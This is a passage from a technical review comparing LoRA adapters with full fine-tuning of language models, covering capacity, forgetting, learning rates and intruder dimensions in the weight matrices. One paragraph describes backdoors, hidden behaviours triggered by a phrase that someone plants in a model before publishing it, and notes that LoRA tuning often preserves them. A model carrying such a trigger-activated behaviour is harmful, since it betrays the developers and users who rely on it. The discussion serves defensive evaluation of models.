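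Ordinary tuning may also use very little of an adapter's capacity. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions. Accuracy on new additions rose from 77% to about 95%, while the adapter stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples, out of the 4.4 million bits it could hold by the estimate of 2 bits per parameter. Arbitrary facts took more capacity. When a random eight-digit number appeared once in the training data and training went over it three times, the adapter stored 4.5 of the number's 26.4 bits. With 16 copies in the data, it stored 23.8 bits.

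This supports the suspicion that the bound is far too high for much of chat tuning. The model could usually add correctly before training, just as a pretrained model already has most of the knowledge an assistant uses. But the 193 bits are only part of what the adapter learned, since the measurement leaves out anything that helps equally on unseen sums.

### Attempts to reproduce the result

Independent reproductions of the original article are limited. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a code repository, contains supervised runs on Qwen3-4B with 6,400 examples. Adapters matched full fine-tuning, and their best learning rate was again about ten times higher. These results confirm the easier part of the claim, that adapters keep up when there is little data, but runs with so few examples hardly test when adapters fall behind.

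Hugging Face, which maintains the post-training library TRL, also published a guide to repeating the experiments. The guide lists settings for supervised runs on Tulu3 and recommends rank 256. However, it reports results from only one reproduction, a reinforcement-learning run, so it adds no evidence about supervised chat tuning.

More useful evidence comes from Baseten, a company that fine-tunes models for customers. In *Practical LoRA Research*, Kirkby and O'Neill (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes and had a judge model apply five pass-or-fail checks to each note. With 1,000 examples, even a rank-1 adapter scored about as well as full fine-tuning. With 30,000, ranks 1 and 4 fell behind, while ranks 8 and above kept up. This matches the pattern Thinking Machines describes, and it appeared on a practical task, in judged quality as well as loss.

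The exact capacity count was less accurate. Rank 4 has four times the parameters of rank 1, so it should have room for four times as many examples. But the loss curve began to level off at about 5,000 examples for rank 1 and about 10,000 for rank 4, only twice as many. The predicted limits are also uncertain, because the article gives about 1,000 output tokens per example in one place and counts only about 200 tokens toward the loss in another. In a run on 25,000 examples, each doubling of the rank lowered the final training loss by about 0.009 nats, with no obvious threshold. The count is enough to show that rank 1 is risky for a large dataset, but I would not trust it to choose between ranks 8 and 16.

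O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran a much larger test, also at Baseten. They tuned nine Qwen3 and Llama models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, on 5,000 examples from each of four customer tasks. They used rank-64 adapters on every matrix and searched for the best learning rate separately for each method. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower validation loss in all 72 matched comparisons. The adapters achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the pretrained model.

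The remaining gap was tiny, averaging 0.008 nats at standard settings for the smallest model and 0.003 for the largest. A gap of 0.003 nats means that the adapter-tuned model gave the correct token about 0.3% less probability on average. But the gap was in the same direction in 72 comparisons, so it is unlikely to be noise, and the claim of identical performance seems slightly too strong.

A lack of capacity can hardly explain this gap. On Qwen3-8B, the rank-64 adapter had roughly 250 million parameters, 3.07% as many as the model and enough to store about 500 million bits. Even if each of the 5,000 examples had contained 40,960 response tokens, the longest context tested, the data would have held only about 205 million bits. Some other difference in how the two methods learn must be responsible.

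Changing the rank had a similarly small effect. On the 4B and 8B models, rank 8 was 0.006 to 0.010 nats worse than rank 64, and rank 128 was at most 0.0008 nats better. O'Neill and colleagues interpret this as a useful capacity threshold near rank 64. But they kept alpha and the learning rate fixed across ranks, so part of the difference may come from those settings.

*How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (October 2026) reports a clearer threshold. It estimates the necessary rank from the structure of the attention layers rather than from the number of bits in the data. In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, adapters at or above that rank ended with a loss close to that of full fine-tuning, and those below it did worse. The tests used three classification tasks from GLUE, so they provide little evidence about the rank needed for open-ended conversation.

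### From loss to chat quality

Thinking Machines' supervised result is strong evidence that adapters match full fine-tuning at predicting held-out text. It is weaker evidence that they match it in chat quality, because neither people nor a judge model compared the tuned models' answers to instructions.

O'Neill and colleagues tested how well loss predicts quality by having GPT-5.5 grade the final assistant turn on 200 held-out examples per task. When they held the model, dataset and tuning method fixed, runs with lower loss generally received better grades. The rank correlations ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that a run with lower loss always received a better grade. This supports using loss to choose among runs of the same method, but does not establish that a difference in loss between adapters and full fine-tuning predicts a difference in quality.

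The direct comparison suggests that lower loss may not mean better performance on judged tasks. Full fine-tuning reached a lower loss in every comparison in the main experiment, but in a separate experiment with one to eight passes over the data, the adapters matched or beat it on the judged tasks. Validation loss also rose after about two passes, while the judged scores held steady or improved. These results favour adapters, but the four tasks were narrow, and the training examples had been refined until they passed the same kind of evaluation that later graded the models, a fixed target that general chat lacks.

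Kirkby and O'Neill say that, in their experience, small differences in loss can lead to significant differences in task performance. In their own data on seven tuning methods, lower training loss was associated with better scores, but the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

The companies behind this evidence also have an interest in cheap training. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes Tinker, Thinking Machines' commercial service, as based on LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, so the company benefits if customers believe that adapters are good enough. But Thinking Machines Lab also tells those customers that LoRA does worse on larger datasets. Dan Biderman, lead author on *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, and Weizhu Chen, one of LoRA's inventors, commented on a draft of the original article. Their comments don't replace a full replication on Tulu3 that grades the trained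 models' chat answers.

### The saving in computation

Thinking Machines also calculates that an adapter needs a little more than two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning per pass over the data. For an N × N weight matrix, full fine-tuning takes N² multiply-adds to compute the output, N² to send the error signal back to the previous layer and N² to compute the gradient for the weights, for a total of 3N².

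An adapter of rank R still needs the first 2N², because the signals have to pass through the frozen matrix in both directions. It avoids computing the large weight gradient. A and B have NR parameters each and need three operations per parameter, which adds 6NR. The ratio of the two costs is

(2N² + 6NR) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2R/N

For a matrix with N = 4096, an adapter needs 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256. The saving disappears at a rank of about 683. The calculation leaves out the attention operations between tokens, which can require a lot of compute in long conversations, and it does not measure training time. It also assumes both methods take the same number of steps, so an adapter that has fallen behind the common loss curve may lose the saving by needing more steps.

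## The case that adapters learn less and forget less

Biderman and colleagues, at Columbia University and Databricks, tested adapters on programming and mathematics more than a year before *LoRA Without Regret* was published. At the ranks most people used, the adapters learned less than full fine-tuning did, but the adapter-tuned models kept more of what the pretrained model could already do. A developer might therefore reasonably prefer an adapter even if it scored slightly lower on the new task.

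Forgetting here means that the pretrained model gets worse at tasks outside the tuning data. It happens because the same weights serve many tasks. Training a model only on Python code will change any weight where a change improves the code, including weights the model needs for common-sense questions, and nothing in the training data corrects the damage.

### The code and math experiments

Biderman and colleagues started every run from Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023. They used two kinds of training, instruction tuning and continued pretraining. In continued pretraining, the model keeps learning to predict the next token in raw text from a particular field.

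| | Code | Math |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Magicoder-Evol-Instruct-110K: 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers | MetaMathQA: 103 million tokens of math problems and solutions |
| Continued pretraining | StarCoder-Python: 20 billion tokens of Python code | OpenWebMath: 14.7 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, partly repeated to reach 20 billion |

"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" compares full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on every weight matrix in every layer, using a learning rate tuned for each method. The instruction runs made 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 passes over the data, with a separate model trained for each length. The continued pretraining models were tested at eight points between 0.25 and 20 billion tokens.

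"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" measured learning with HumanEval for code and GSM8K for math. HumanEval has 164 problems, each asking for a short Python function that must pass a set of tests. The model made 50 attempts at each problem, and its score is the share of attempts that passed. GSM8K tests the model on 1,319 grade-school word problems.

The measure of forgetting is the average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, and a higher average means less forgetting. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In WinoGrande, it identifies what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and in ARC-Challenge, it answers school science questions. Random guessing would score about 0.33, because WinoGrande offers two options and the other tests usually offer four.

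### How much the adapters learned

Rank made a large difference on the code instructions. After four passes, the adapters scored 0.358 at rank 16, 0.417 at rank 64 and 0.498 at rank 256. The gap between ranks 16 and 256 is about 23 of the 164 problems. Full fine-tuning scored 0.470 after four passes and reached its best score, 0.497, after eight. Rank 256 therefore matched the best score from full fine-tuning, but the ranks most practitioners used did not.

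The adapters came closer to full fine-tuning on math instructions. Rank 64 reached 0.624 and rank 256 reached 0.634, against 0.642 for full fine-tuning. These gaps are small, since a score in this range has a standard error of about 0.013 on 1,319 problems. The adapters needed more training, however. Full fine-tuning reached 0.641 after two passes, while rank 256 took eight to reach its best score. Biderman and colleagues suggest that lower ranks are enough here because math problems written in English are closer to the pretraining data than code is.

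In continued pretraining, LoRA did not match full fine-tuning at any rank. On code, rank 256 scored 0.224 after 20 billion tokens, while full fine-tuning reached 0.218 after 4 billion and 0.263 after 20 billion. On math, measured by GSM8K, the best adapter score was 0.203 and the best full fine-tuning score was 0.293. Rank 16 scored 0.158 on GSM8K after 20 billion tokens, barely above the untuned model's 0.145.

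Thinking Machines' capacity estimate predicts this gap. A rank-256 adapter on Llama-2-7B has about 640 million parameters, enough capacity for about 1.3 billion tokens, and the models were trained on about 15 times as many.

The capacity estimate explains the results on code instructions less well. The rank-64 adapter should have had capacity for about 320 million tokens, over four times the 73 million in the data, yet it scored five points below full fine-tuning after four passes through the data. The adapter may have learned slowly, or its training settings may have limited it.

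### How much the models forgot

The scores for forgetting show a large advantage for adapters on code and a small one, or none, on math:

| Average on the three retention tests | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code instructions, 4 passes | 0.652 | 0.632 | 0.631 | 0.512 |
| Code instructions, 16 passes | 0.609 | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.414 |
| Math instructions, 4 passes | 0.616 | 0.608 | 0.599 | 0.590 |
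| Math instructions, 16 passes | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.567 | 0.559 |
| Code pretraining, 20 billion tokens | 0.635 | 0.626 | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| Math pretraining, 20 billion tokens | 0.637 | 0.627 | 0.616 | 0.618 |

After 16 passes over the code instructions, the fully fine-tuned model was only about eight points better than guessing. Adapters only slowed this decline. The rank-64 model had forgotten as much after 16 passes as the fully fine-tuned model had after four.

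On math, a rank-256 adapter offered little protection against forgetting. After training on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, its average score was slightly below full fine-tuning's. Those pages are mostly English text, and the models forgot least when trained on them. How much an adapter protects a model seems to depend on how much the data would otherwise make it forget.

### Do adapters forget less only because they learn less?

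A low rate of forgetting can be misleading, because a model that never trained on the new task would forget nothing. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT, an older and much smaller language model, learned several classification tasks one after another. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and only 0.6 with LoRA. But final accuracy, averaged over the tasks, was higher with full fine-tuning (64.5%) than with LoRA (59.5%).

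To deal with this, Biderman and colleagues plotted learning against forgetting for each model. If adapters offer a better trade-off, adapter-tuned models should have forgotten less than fully fine-tuned models that learned equally well. The table below pairs runs from their results that match as closely as possible on learning, forgetting, or both.

| Training | Rank 256: learning / retention | Full fine-tuning: learning / retention |
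|---|---|---|
| Code instructions | 0.498 / 0.631 (4 passes) | 0.497 / 0.446 (8 passes) |
| Math instructions | 0.625 / 0.599 (4 passes) | 0.641 / 0.599 (2 passes) |
| Code pretraining | 0.224 / 0.617 (20 billion tokens) | 0.218 / 0.599 (4 billion tokens) |
| Math pretraining | 0.202 / 0.616 (20 billion tokens) | 0.293 / 0.618 (20 billion tokens) |

On code instructions, the adapter learned as much as full fine-tuning and scored 18 points higher on the retention tests, so learning less can't fully explain why it forgot less. In continued pretraining on code, it also retained slightly more at equal HumanEval scores, but it needed five times as much data to reach those scores and never matched full fine-tuning's highest scores.

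Full fine-tuning does better on math. In continued pretraining it scored nine points higher than LoRA on GSM8K with the same retention. On math instructions its advantage was small enough to be noise, and LoRA at rank 64 after four passes (0.624 and 0.608) gave up some accuracy for slightly better retention. Biderman and colleagues conclude, less simply than their title suggests, that the different patterns make it hard to say whether the two methods offer fundamentally different trade-offs.

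### Dropout, weight decay and varied answers

Adapters may reduce forgetting because they act as regularization, which keeps training from fitting the data too closely. Biderman and colleagues compared them on the code instructions with two standard kinds of regularization: weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step, and attention dropout, which randomly ignores some of the connections between tokens during training. Adding either one to full fine-tuning barely changed how much the model learned or forgot, except that results with weight decay generally got worse after eight or more passes. An adapter of rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot much less.

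This is a weak test of the alternatives. The experiments covered only two strengths of each, and since neither alternative reduced learning much at first, the settings may have been too mild to restrict anything. Weight decay is also an odd way to prevent forgetting, because it pulls the weights toward zero instead of toward their pretrained values. Full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate, which changes the weights less, would have been a more natural comparison.

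Adapters also preserved more variety in the answers. Among 50 solutions to each HumanEval problem, the fully fine-tuned model produced the fewest distinct ones, the untuned model produced the most, and the adapter-tuned models were in between. This was true of both correct and incorrect solutions. The measure is crude, though, because it treats two programs as different if a single character differs, so even renaming a variable counts as a new solution.

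A better test is whether the variety helps the model solve more problems when it has several attempts. HumanEval measures this by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n attempts pass, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one correct program among four attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. A model that repeats itself gains little from extra attempts, so useful variety should help the adapters more as k increases.

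Biderman and colleagues drew 256 solutions per problem at a sampling temperature of 0.8, which makes the output more random. The gap between the methods narrowed as more attempts were allowed, but the rank-256 model never overtook the fully fine-tuned one. The main text reports them as level from 64 attempts, while the appendix shows full fine-tuning ahead throughout. Full fine-tuning was also ahead on single attempts, although rank 256 had scored higher at the lower temperature of the main experiment, after the same four passes through the training data. The adapters' answers may be more varied, but on these problems the extra variety did not make them more useful.

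### Lowering the learning rate instead

The 2024 comparison used the learning rate at which each method performed best on the new task. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, argue that this choice produced much of the adapters' advantage. They trained Llama-2-7B on MetaMathQA for one pass, using four learning rates for full fine-tuning and four for adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256. They tested the models at several points in each run.

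Adapters again learned less and forgot less when each method was judged only at the learning rate that gave its best math score. At lower learning rates, full fine-tuning learned more and forgot less than the adapters. The same was true for a version of GPT-2 with 123 million weights. For every adapter checkpoint, some full fine-tuning checkpoint had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Higher-rank adapters generally had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than lower-rank ones, the opposite of what one would expect if low rank itself protected the model from forgetting.

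An approximation that Liu and colleagues use in their theory helps explain why the learning rate matters so much. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, written as one long list of numbers. Pretraining ends near a minimum of the pretraining loss, where the slope is close to zero, so a small change raises that loss by about

½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The new task's loss is not at a minimum, so at first it falls roughly in proportion to Δ. If a lower learning rate halves the change to the weights, the model learns about half as much but forgets only a quarter as much.

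This formula does not include the rank of the update. Forgetting depends on how large the change is and whether it points in directions where the pretraining loss rises steeply. A rank-1 change in a steep direction can cause more forgetting than a full-rank change spread over flat ones. But the approximation holds only for small changes, and 16 passes over code instructions may well change the weights too much for it to apply.

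Liu and colleagues have a good argument against the general claim that low rank reduces forgetting. But the adapter settings they list are all for MetaMathQA, where Biderman and colleagues had also found a slightly better trade-off with full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' result does not show whether a lower learning rate would remove the 18-point gap on code instructions, which is by far the strongest evidence for adapters.

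Evidence from newer models also suggests that models can forget much less in ordinary training than people assume. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to call software tools. Compared with the settings that scored best on this new task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the task score by about one point but preserved 9.3 points on a set of older abilities. On Llama-3.1-8B, they found supervised fine-tuning settings that brought large gains on MMLU with essentially no forgetting. They mainly compare ordinary training with a method that trains the model on its own answers, not with LoRA, but the lesson about choosing settings applies to both comparisons.

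They recommend choosing the settings that give the highest sum of new-task accuracy and average accuracy on older abilities. By this sum, LoRA at rank 256 is far ahead in the 2024 code-instruction results, at 1.129 against 0.982 for full fine-tuning after four passes. The best checkpoints tie on code pretraining, at 0.841, and full fine-tuning wins narrowly on math instructions and clearly on math pretraining. However, weighting the two accuracies equally is arbitrary, and a developer who cares mostly about code would choose differently.

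*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the two methods directly on Qwen2.5-1.5B and found no advantage for adapters. Both were trained on knowledge questions from four tests at the same learning rate. In total, the rank-16 adapter learned 551 answers and forgot 705, while full fine-tuning learned 549 and forgot 703. This is a narrow test, because the adapter covered only the attention matrices and training used plain gradient descent, which few people use for language models, but it does compare forgetting at nearly equal learning.

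Lowering the learning rate does not always reduce forgetting in full fine-tuning to LoRA's level. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After training on satellite images, the fully fine-tuned model kept 41.2% of its accuracy on an unrelated image test, while the LoRA model kept 86.4% and was only two points less accurate on the new task. Even at the lowest learning rate tested, full fine-tuning kept just 55.0%. These results may not carry over to language models, but they are a reason to doubt that LoRA's advantage comes only from poorly chosen learning rates.

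### Adapters that forget less

Models fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA still forget, and several recent methods try to reduce this. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA caused a substantial drop in performance on the original domain. Its method penalizes changes to weights that matter to that domain, which it identifies by estimating how sharply the loss curves in each direction, much like H in the formula above. A stronger penalty preserves more of the original performance but slows learning.

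Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026), in *Least but not Last*, change the adapter's initial weights instead. They split the pretrained matrix into rank-one pieces, sort them by size, and build the initial adapter from some of them. Earlier methods used the largest or smallest pieces, but Quercia and colleagues got a better balance between learning and forgetting from those in the middle, on a range of language and image tasks.

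Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, focus on how evenly an adapter uses its rank. They take the sizes σ₁, σ₂, … of the update's rank-one pieces, divide each by their total to get shares pᵢ, and define the effective rank as

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Two equal pieces give an effective rank of 2. If one piece has 90% of the total and the other 10%, the effective rank is about 1.4, although the ordinary rank is still 2.

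Their main experiment used a mixture of math problems, translation and instructions in Hausa, a West African language. They adapted one MLP matrix per layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B at rank 896, the highest rank such a matrix can have. The average effective rank of the adapters was only 361. Adding a reward for higher effective rank to the training objective improved both learning and retention:

| Method | Perplexity on the training mixture | Perplexity on wiki text |
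|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 4.77 | 19.6 |
| Direct training of the same matrices | 5.64 | 16.56 |
| LoRA with the reward for effective rank | 4.53 | 14.65 |

Lower perplexity is better, so standard LoRA learned more and forgot more than direct training in this experiment, the reverse of the usual claim. At rank 896 the adapter can make any change to these matrices that direct training can, so the difference must come from how the two methods train. The figures for direct training come from a single run. Direct training also had lower perplexity than either adapter on held-out code, so neither method is better on every measure.

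Sawada and Goyal also tested three much more restricted adapters. These forgot little, keeping wiki perplexity between 13.0 and 13.2, because they had learned little from the training mixture, on which their perplexity was 9.7 or higher.

Even with these methods available, standard LoRA is still a reasonable choice among adapters. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five alternatives in 12 settings, including math and coding, and LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in nine. The comparison covered only adapters, so it does not estimate the gap to full fine-tuning.

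### What carries over to chat

Tuning for code or math can require a model to learn far more new skill than tuning for chat. Training on MetaMathQA raised Llama-2-7B's GSM8K score from 0.145 to over 0.6, whereas Guanaco became a capable chatbot with almost no change in its knowledge score. Chat data is also mostly ordinary language, so it is less like Python than like the math text, where small ranks did fairly well. When Biderman and colleagues trained on a broad mixture that included conversations, even rank 16 matched full fine-tuning on MT-bench within the margin of error.

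Forgetting also depends on the amount of training. It was worst after 8 or 16 passes over the code instructions, while the Guanaco models were trained for about three passes over their data. Two or three passes of full fine-tuning on ordinary conversations may cause too little forgetting for an adapter's advantage to matter much.

Llama-2-7B is also an old model. Newer models are generally pretrained on more code and mathematics, so tuning on these subjects may now add less new skill and require a smaller change to the model. But longer pretraining could make a model more prone to forgetting, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that links forgetting to the length of pretraining. The 2024 numbers are therefore a poor guide to how much a current chat model would learn or forget.

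The three retention tests miss many changes that users would notice. A chat model could keep its score on pronouns and school science while getting worse at following instructions or refusing harmful requests. Joshi and colleagues include both abilities, along with resistance to jailbreaks, among their nine measures of retained ability. A comparison of adapters and full fine-tuning for chat would need at least that range of measures.

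Developers may also want a model to forget something, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular word or phrase triggers. Someone can plant one in a model before publishing it. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) explains that full fine-tuning on clean data may overwrite the link between the trigger and the behaviour, while LoRA often preserves it. Keeping more of the original model can therefore be a security risk for a developer who starts from a model of uncertain origin.

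## The case that equal scores hide different models

Two models with the same score can still differ in other ways, as Biderman and colleagues' code-tuned models did on the retention tests. Other researchers have compared LoRA and fully fine-tuned models more directly, looking at which tokens they choose and how training changed their weight matrices.

### Which tokens change

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) studied chat models by tuning LLaMA-2 at 7 and 13 billion weights, with some runs at 70 billion, along with Mistral 7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. Their training sets ranged in size from LIMA, with 1,000 long answers, to Tulu-V2-Mix, with 326,000 examples, and included Alpaca, Dolly (15,000 examples written by people) and MedInstruct (52,000 medical examples). The adapters had rank 8, and ranks from 2 to 32 gave similar results.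 Most tests used 800 open-ended instructions with no follow-up questions.

To measure what tuning had changed, they had the tuned model answer an instruction, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the pretrained model the same instruction and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token. They called the token unshifted if the pretrained model ranked it first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

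Suppose the tuned model continues "Lightning is" with "typically", which counts as a shifted token because the pretrained model ranks it eighth. If both models then rank the same word first after "Lightning is typically", that word is unshifted, even though the pretrained model would not have chosen "typically" itself.

LoRA changed the token probabilities only slightly, and training on more data hardly increased the change. Full fine-tuning changed them much more. LoRA's changes were largest in the first 5% of each sentence and then dropped sharply, while those from full fine-tuning were spread more evenly. After training on Alpaca, the tokens that shifted in the LoRA model were mostly words such as "However" and "typically", while those in the fully fine-tuned model included words of every kind.

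Ghosh and colleagues conclude that LoRA mainly teaches a model how to begin a sentence and what style to use, and that pretrained knowledge supplies the rest.

### Why a smaller change could be better

They count this as an advantage because they think a model's pretrained knowledge is more reliable than what it learns from instruction data. Four experts marked false or unhelpful phrases in the models' answers. About 72% of these phrases also appeared in the tuning data, and about 89% of their tokens were shifted or marginal. For example, when asked about the largest and shortest words in English, one fully fine-tuned model borrowed from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

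A phrase can appear in the training data by coincidence, so the experts also judged whether each one came from an example about a similar concept. They thought so for 87% of 1,000 phrases from fully fine-tuned models, but only 13.9% of 500 from LoRA models. These figures describe where the errors came from, not how often each kind of model made them.

The quality scores are more useful for that comparison. GPT-4 Turbo graded each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. These are the averages of the five grades for LLaMA-2 7B after training on different amounts of Tulu-V2-Mix:

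| Training examples | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 3.41 | 2.51 |
| 50,000 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| 150,000 | 3.53 | 2.77 |
| 326,000 | 3.55 | 3.15 |

With 1,000 examples, LoRA averaged 3.23, slightly higher than full fine-tuning scored with the whole collection. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that more data does not help LoRA, but the table suggests that it helps a little. Full fine-tuning improved faster, and the researchers acknowledge that it may add useful knowledge at a larger scale.

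On MedInstruct, LoRA's average was only 0.12 higher than full fine-tuning's for the 7B model trained on all 52,000 examples. For the 13B model trained on 1,000 of them, full fine-tuning scored higher, at 4.34 against 4.20.

### One learning rate for both methods

The biggest weakness of this comparison is the learning rate. Both methods used 5 × 10⁻⁵, but Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so at least one method was probably far from its best rate. A rate too low for LoRA would by itself keep its token changes small, and a rate too high for full fine-tuning would make its token changes large.

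The Alpaca scores also suggest that something was wrong with the full fine-tuning runs. LoRA averaged 3.14 and full fine-tuning 2.42, a very large gap for one model trained on the same data. The QLoRA paper found no difference between adapters and full fine-tuning on Alpaca after a search for good settings, although it scored outputs by word overlap.

Ghosh and colleagues note that token probabilities also change little in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, as they do in LoRA models. Meta's chat version of LLaMA-2 7B outscored every version they tuned, which they attribute to reinforcement learning or better data. They also reduced false statements under full fine-tuning by shortening the answers in the training set, because the model was no longer trained to pad its answers with details it had not learned.

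The study shows that two tuned models can differ a great deal in conversation, but not that this happens when both are tuned well. Its models also had unequal scores, so it cannot establish that models with equal scores can differ in this way.

### New directions in the weight matrices

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues come closer to comparing models with equal scores in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024). They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks, and LoRA and full fine-tuning scored within about one point of each other on four of them. They also examined 7-billion-parameter models that others had fine-tuned, including Biderman and colleagues' code and math models.

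Their method uses the singular value decomposition, applied this time to a whole weight matrix rather than to its update:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The u and v vectors are the singular vectors, and each σ is the size of its piece. The u vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the v vectors. The largest pieces, which have the most influence, come first.

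Shuttleworth and colleagues decomposed each matrix before and after tuning. They compared each of the ten highest-ranking u vectors of the tuned matrix with every u vector of the pretrained matrix. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If a vector's best match was below a chosen threshold, they called it an intruder dimension. They counted the intruder dimensions across all the matrices in the model and repeated the count with different thresholds.

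A vector can have low similarity to every one of the pretrained vectors, even though together they cover every possible direction, because it can be spread thinly over all of them. In four dimensions, (½, ½, ½, ½) has a similarity of only 0.5 with each axis. In 4096 dimensions, a vector spread equally over all the axes has a similarity of 1/64, or about 0.016, with each.

LoRA produced many intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning produced almost none across thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to directions that were already important, whereas LoRA added new directions that grew and moved up the ranking during training.

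The adapter's low rank helps explain why intruder dimensions appear. An adapter must fit its whole change into a few directions, so some of them can become comparable in size to the largest components of the pretrained matrix. Multiplying B by A also exaggerates differences in size between the components of the update. When the researchers fixed A so that all its singular values were 1 and trained only B, the number of high-ranking intruder dimensions fell sharply.

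The contrast is weaker when the count extends beyond the top ten singular vectors of each matrix. In the code-tuned LLaMA-2 models, LoRA and full fine-tuning then had very similar numbers of intruder dimensions. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest this is because code is so different from ordinary language that full fine-tuning also has to make larger changes.

### Whether better settings remove them

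Higher ranks produced fewer intruder dimensions. In RoBERTa, they were common up to rank 16 and rare at rank 64. In LLaMA-2 7B, they were still present at rank 256, but a rank-2048 adapter trained on math looked much like full fine-tuning.

Part of the trend in RoBERTa may come from the learning rate. The researchers set alpha to 2r and kept alpha times the learning rate at 2.4 × 10⁻³, so the learning rate fell from 1.2 × 10⁻³ at rank 1 to about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ at rank 64. In a separate test at a fixed rank of 8, they found that lower learning rates lead to fewer intruder dimensions. The RoBERTa runs therefore do not separate the effect of rank from that of the learning rate.

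With alpha fixed at 8 instead of 2r, adapters of every rank had intruder dimensions, and the models forgot more, although they did about as well on their tasks. High-rank adapters also had a lower effective rank (the measure that Sawada and Goyal used). For a rank-768 adapter, it was more than 100 with alpha at 2r but less than 50 with alpha at 8.

Good settings therefore reduce intruder dimensions but do not always remove them. The LLaMA-2 models are the best evidence that they persist, because Biderman and colleagues had tuned the learning rate for each method.

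### Scaling the intruder dimensions down

A new direction in a matrix might be harmless. To find out, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the largest intruder dimension in each matrix that had one and changed its size after training:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here W₀ is the pretrained matrix. With λ = 1, nothing changes. With λ = 0.7, the intruder dimension keeps 70% of its size, and with λ = 0 it disappears.

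They then measured task accuracy and forgetting. Forgetting was the increase in loss on text like that used in pretraining. If tuning raised this loss from 2.0 to 2.1 and scaling brought it down to 2.08, forgetting would have fallen by 20%. For LLaMA-2 7B, the percentage changes were:

| Training data and rank | λ = 0.7: accuracy / forgetting | λ = 0.3: accuracy / forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMathQA, rank 16 | −2.7 / −28.2 | −15.0 / −46.5 |
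| MetaMathQA, rank 64 | +0.3 / −14.2 | −5.8 / −29.1 |
| MetaMathQA, rank 256 | +0.5 / −15.5 | −0.1 / −33.3 |
| Magicoder, rank 16 | −0.1 / −13.2 | −1.6 / −37.5 |
| Magicoder, rank 64 | +0.3 / −4.3 | −5.0 / −12.7 |
| Magicoder, rank 256 | −0.9 / −7.0 | −4.3 / −12.8 |

Scaling down the intruder dimensions slightly removed some of the forgetting with almost no loss of accuracy. Scaling them down further removed more, but sometimes badly hurt performance on the task, as with the rank-16 math model. The intruder dimensions therefore contain some of what the model learned, but they are often larger than necessary for the task.

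A control experiment on RoBERTa strengthens the causal claim. When the researchers instead shrank a neighbouring pretrained piece of similar size, forgetting increased and accuracy fell more sharply, which shows that shrinking just any large piece of the matrix does not restore what the model has lost.

These results are consistent with the evidence that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, as it also did in the standard RoBERTa runs. The intruder dimensions account for part of the forgetting that LoRA does cause. At high learning rates, where these dimensions were most common, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. He and colleagues cite this work as further confirmation that LoRA reduces forgetting but don't mention the exception at high learning rates.

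When RoBERTa learned the six tasks one after another, performance on earlier tasks also fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. The researchers merged each adapter into the weights before starting the next, and intruder dimensions accumulated. This could matter for chat models, which usually go through several stages of training. But *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* found that LoRA forgot far less than full fine-tuning when BERT learned a sequence of tasks, so the result is not general.

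### How much of this applies to chat

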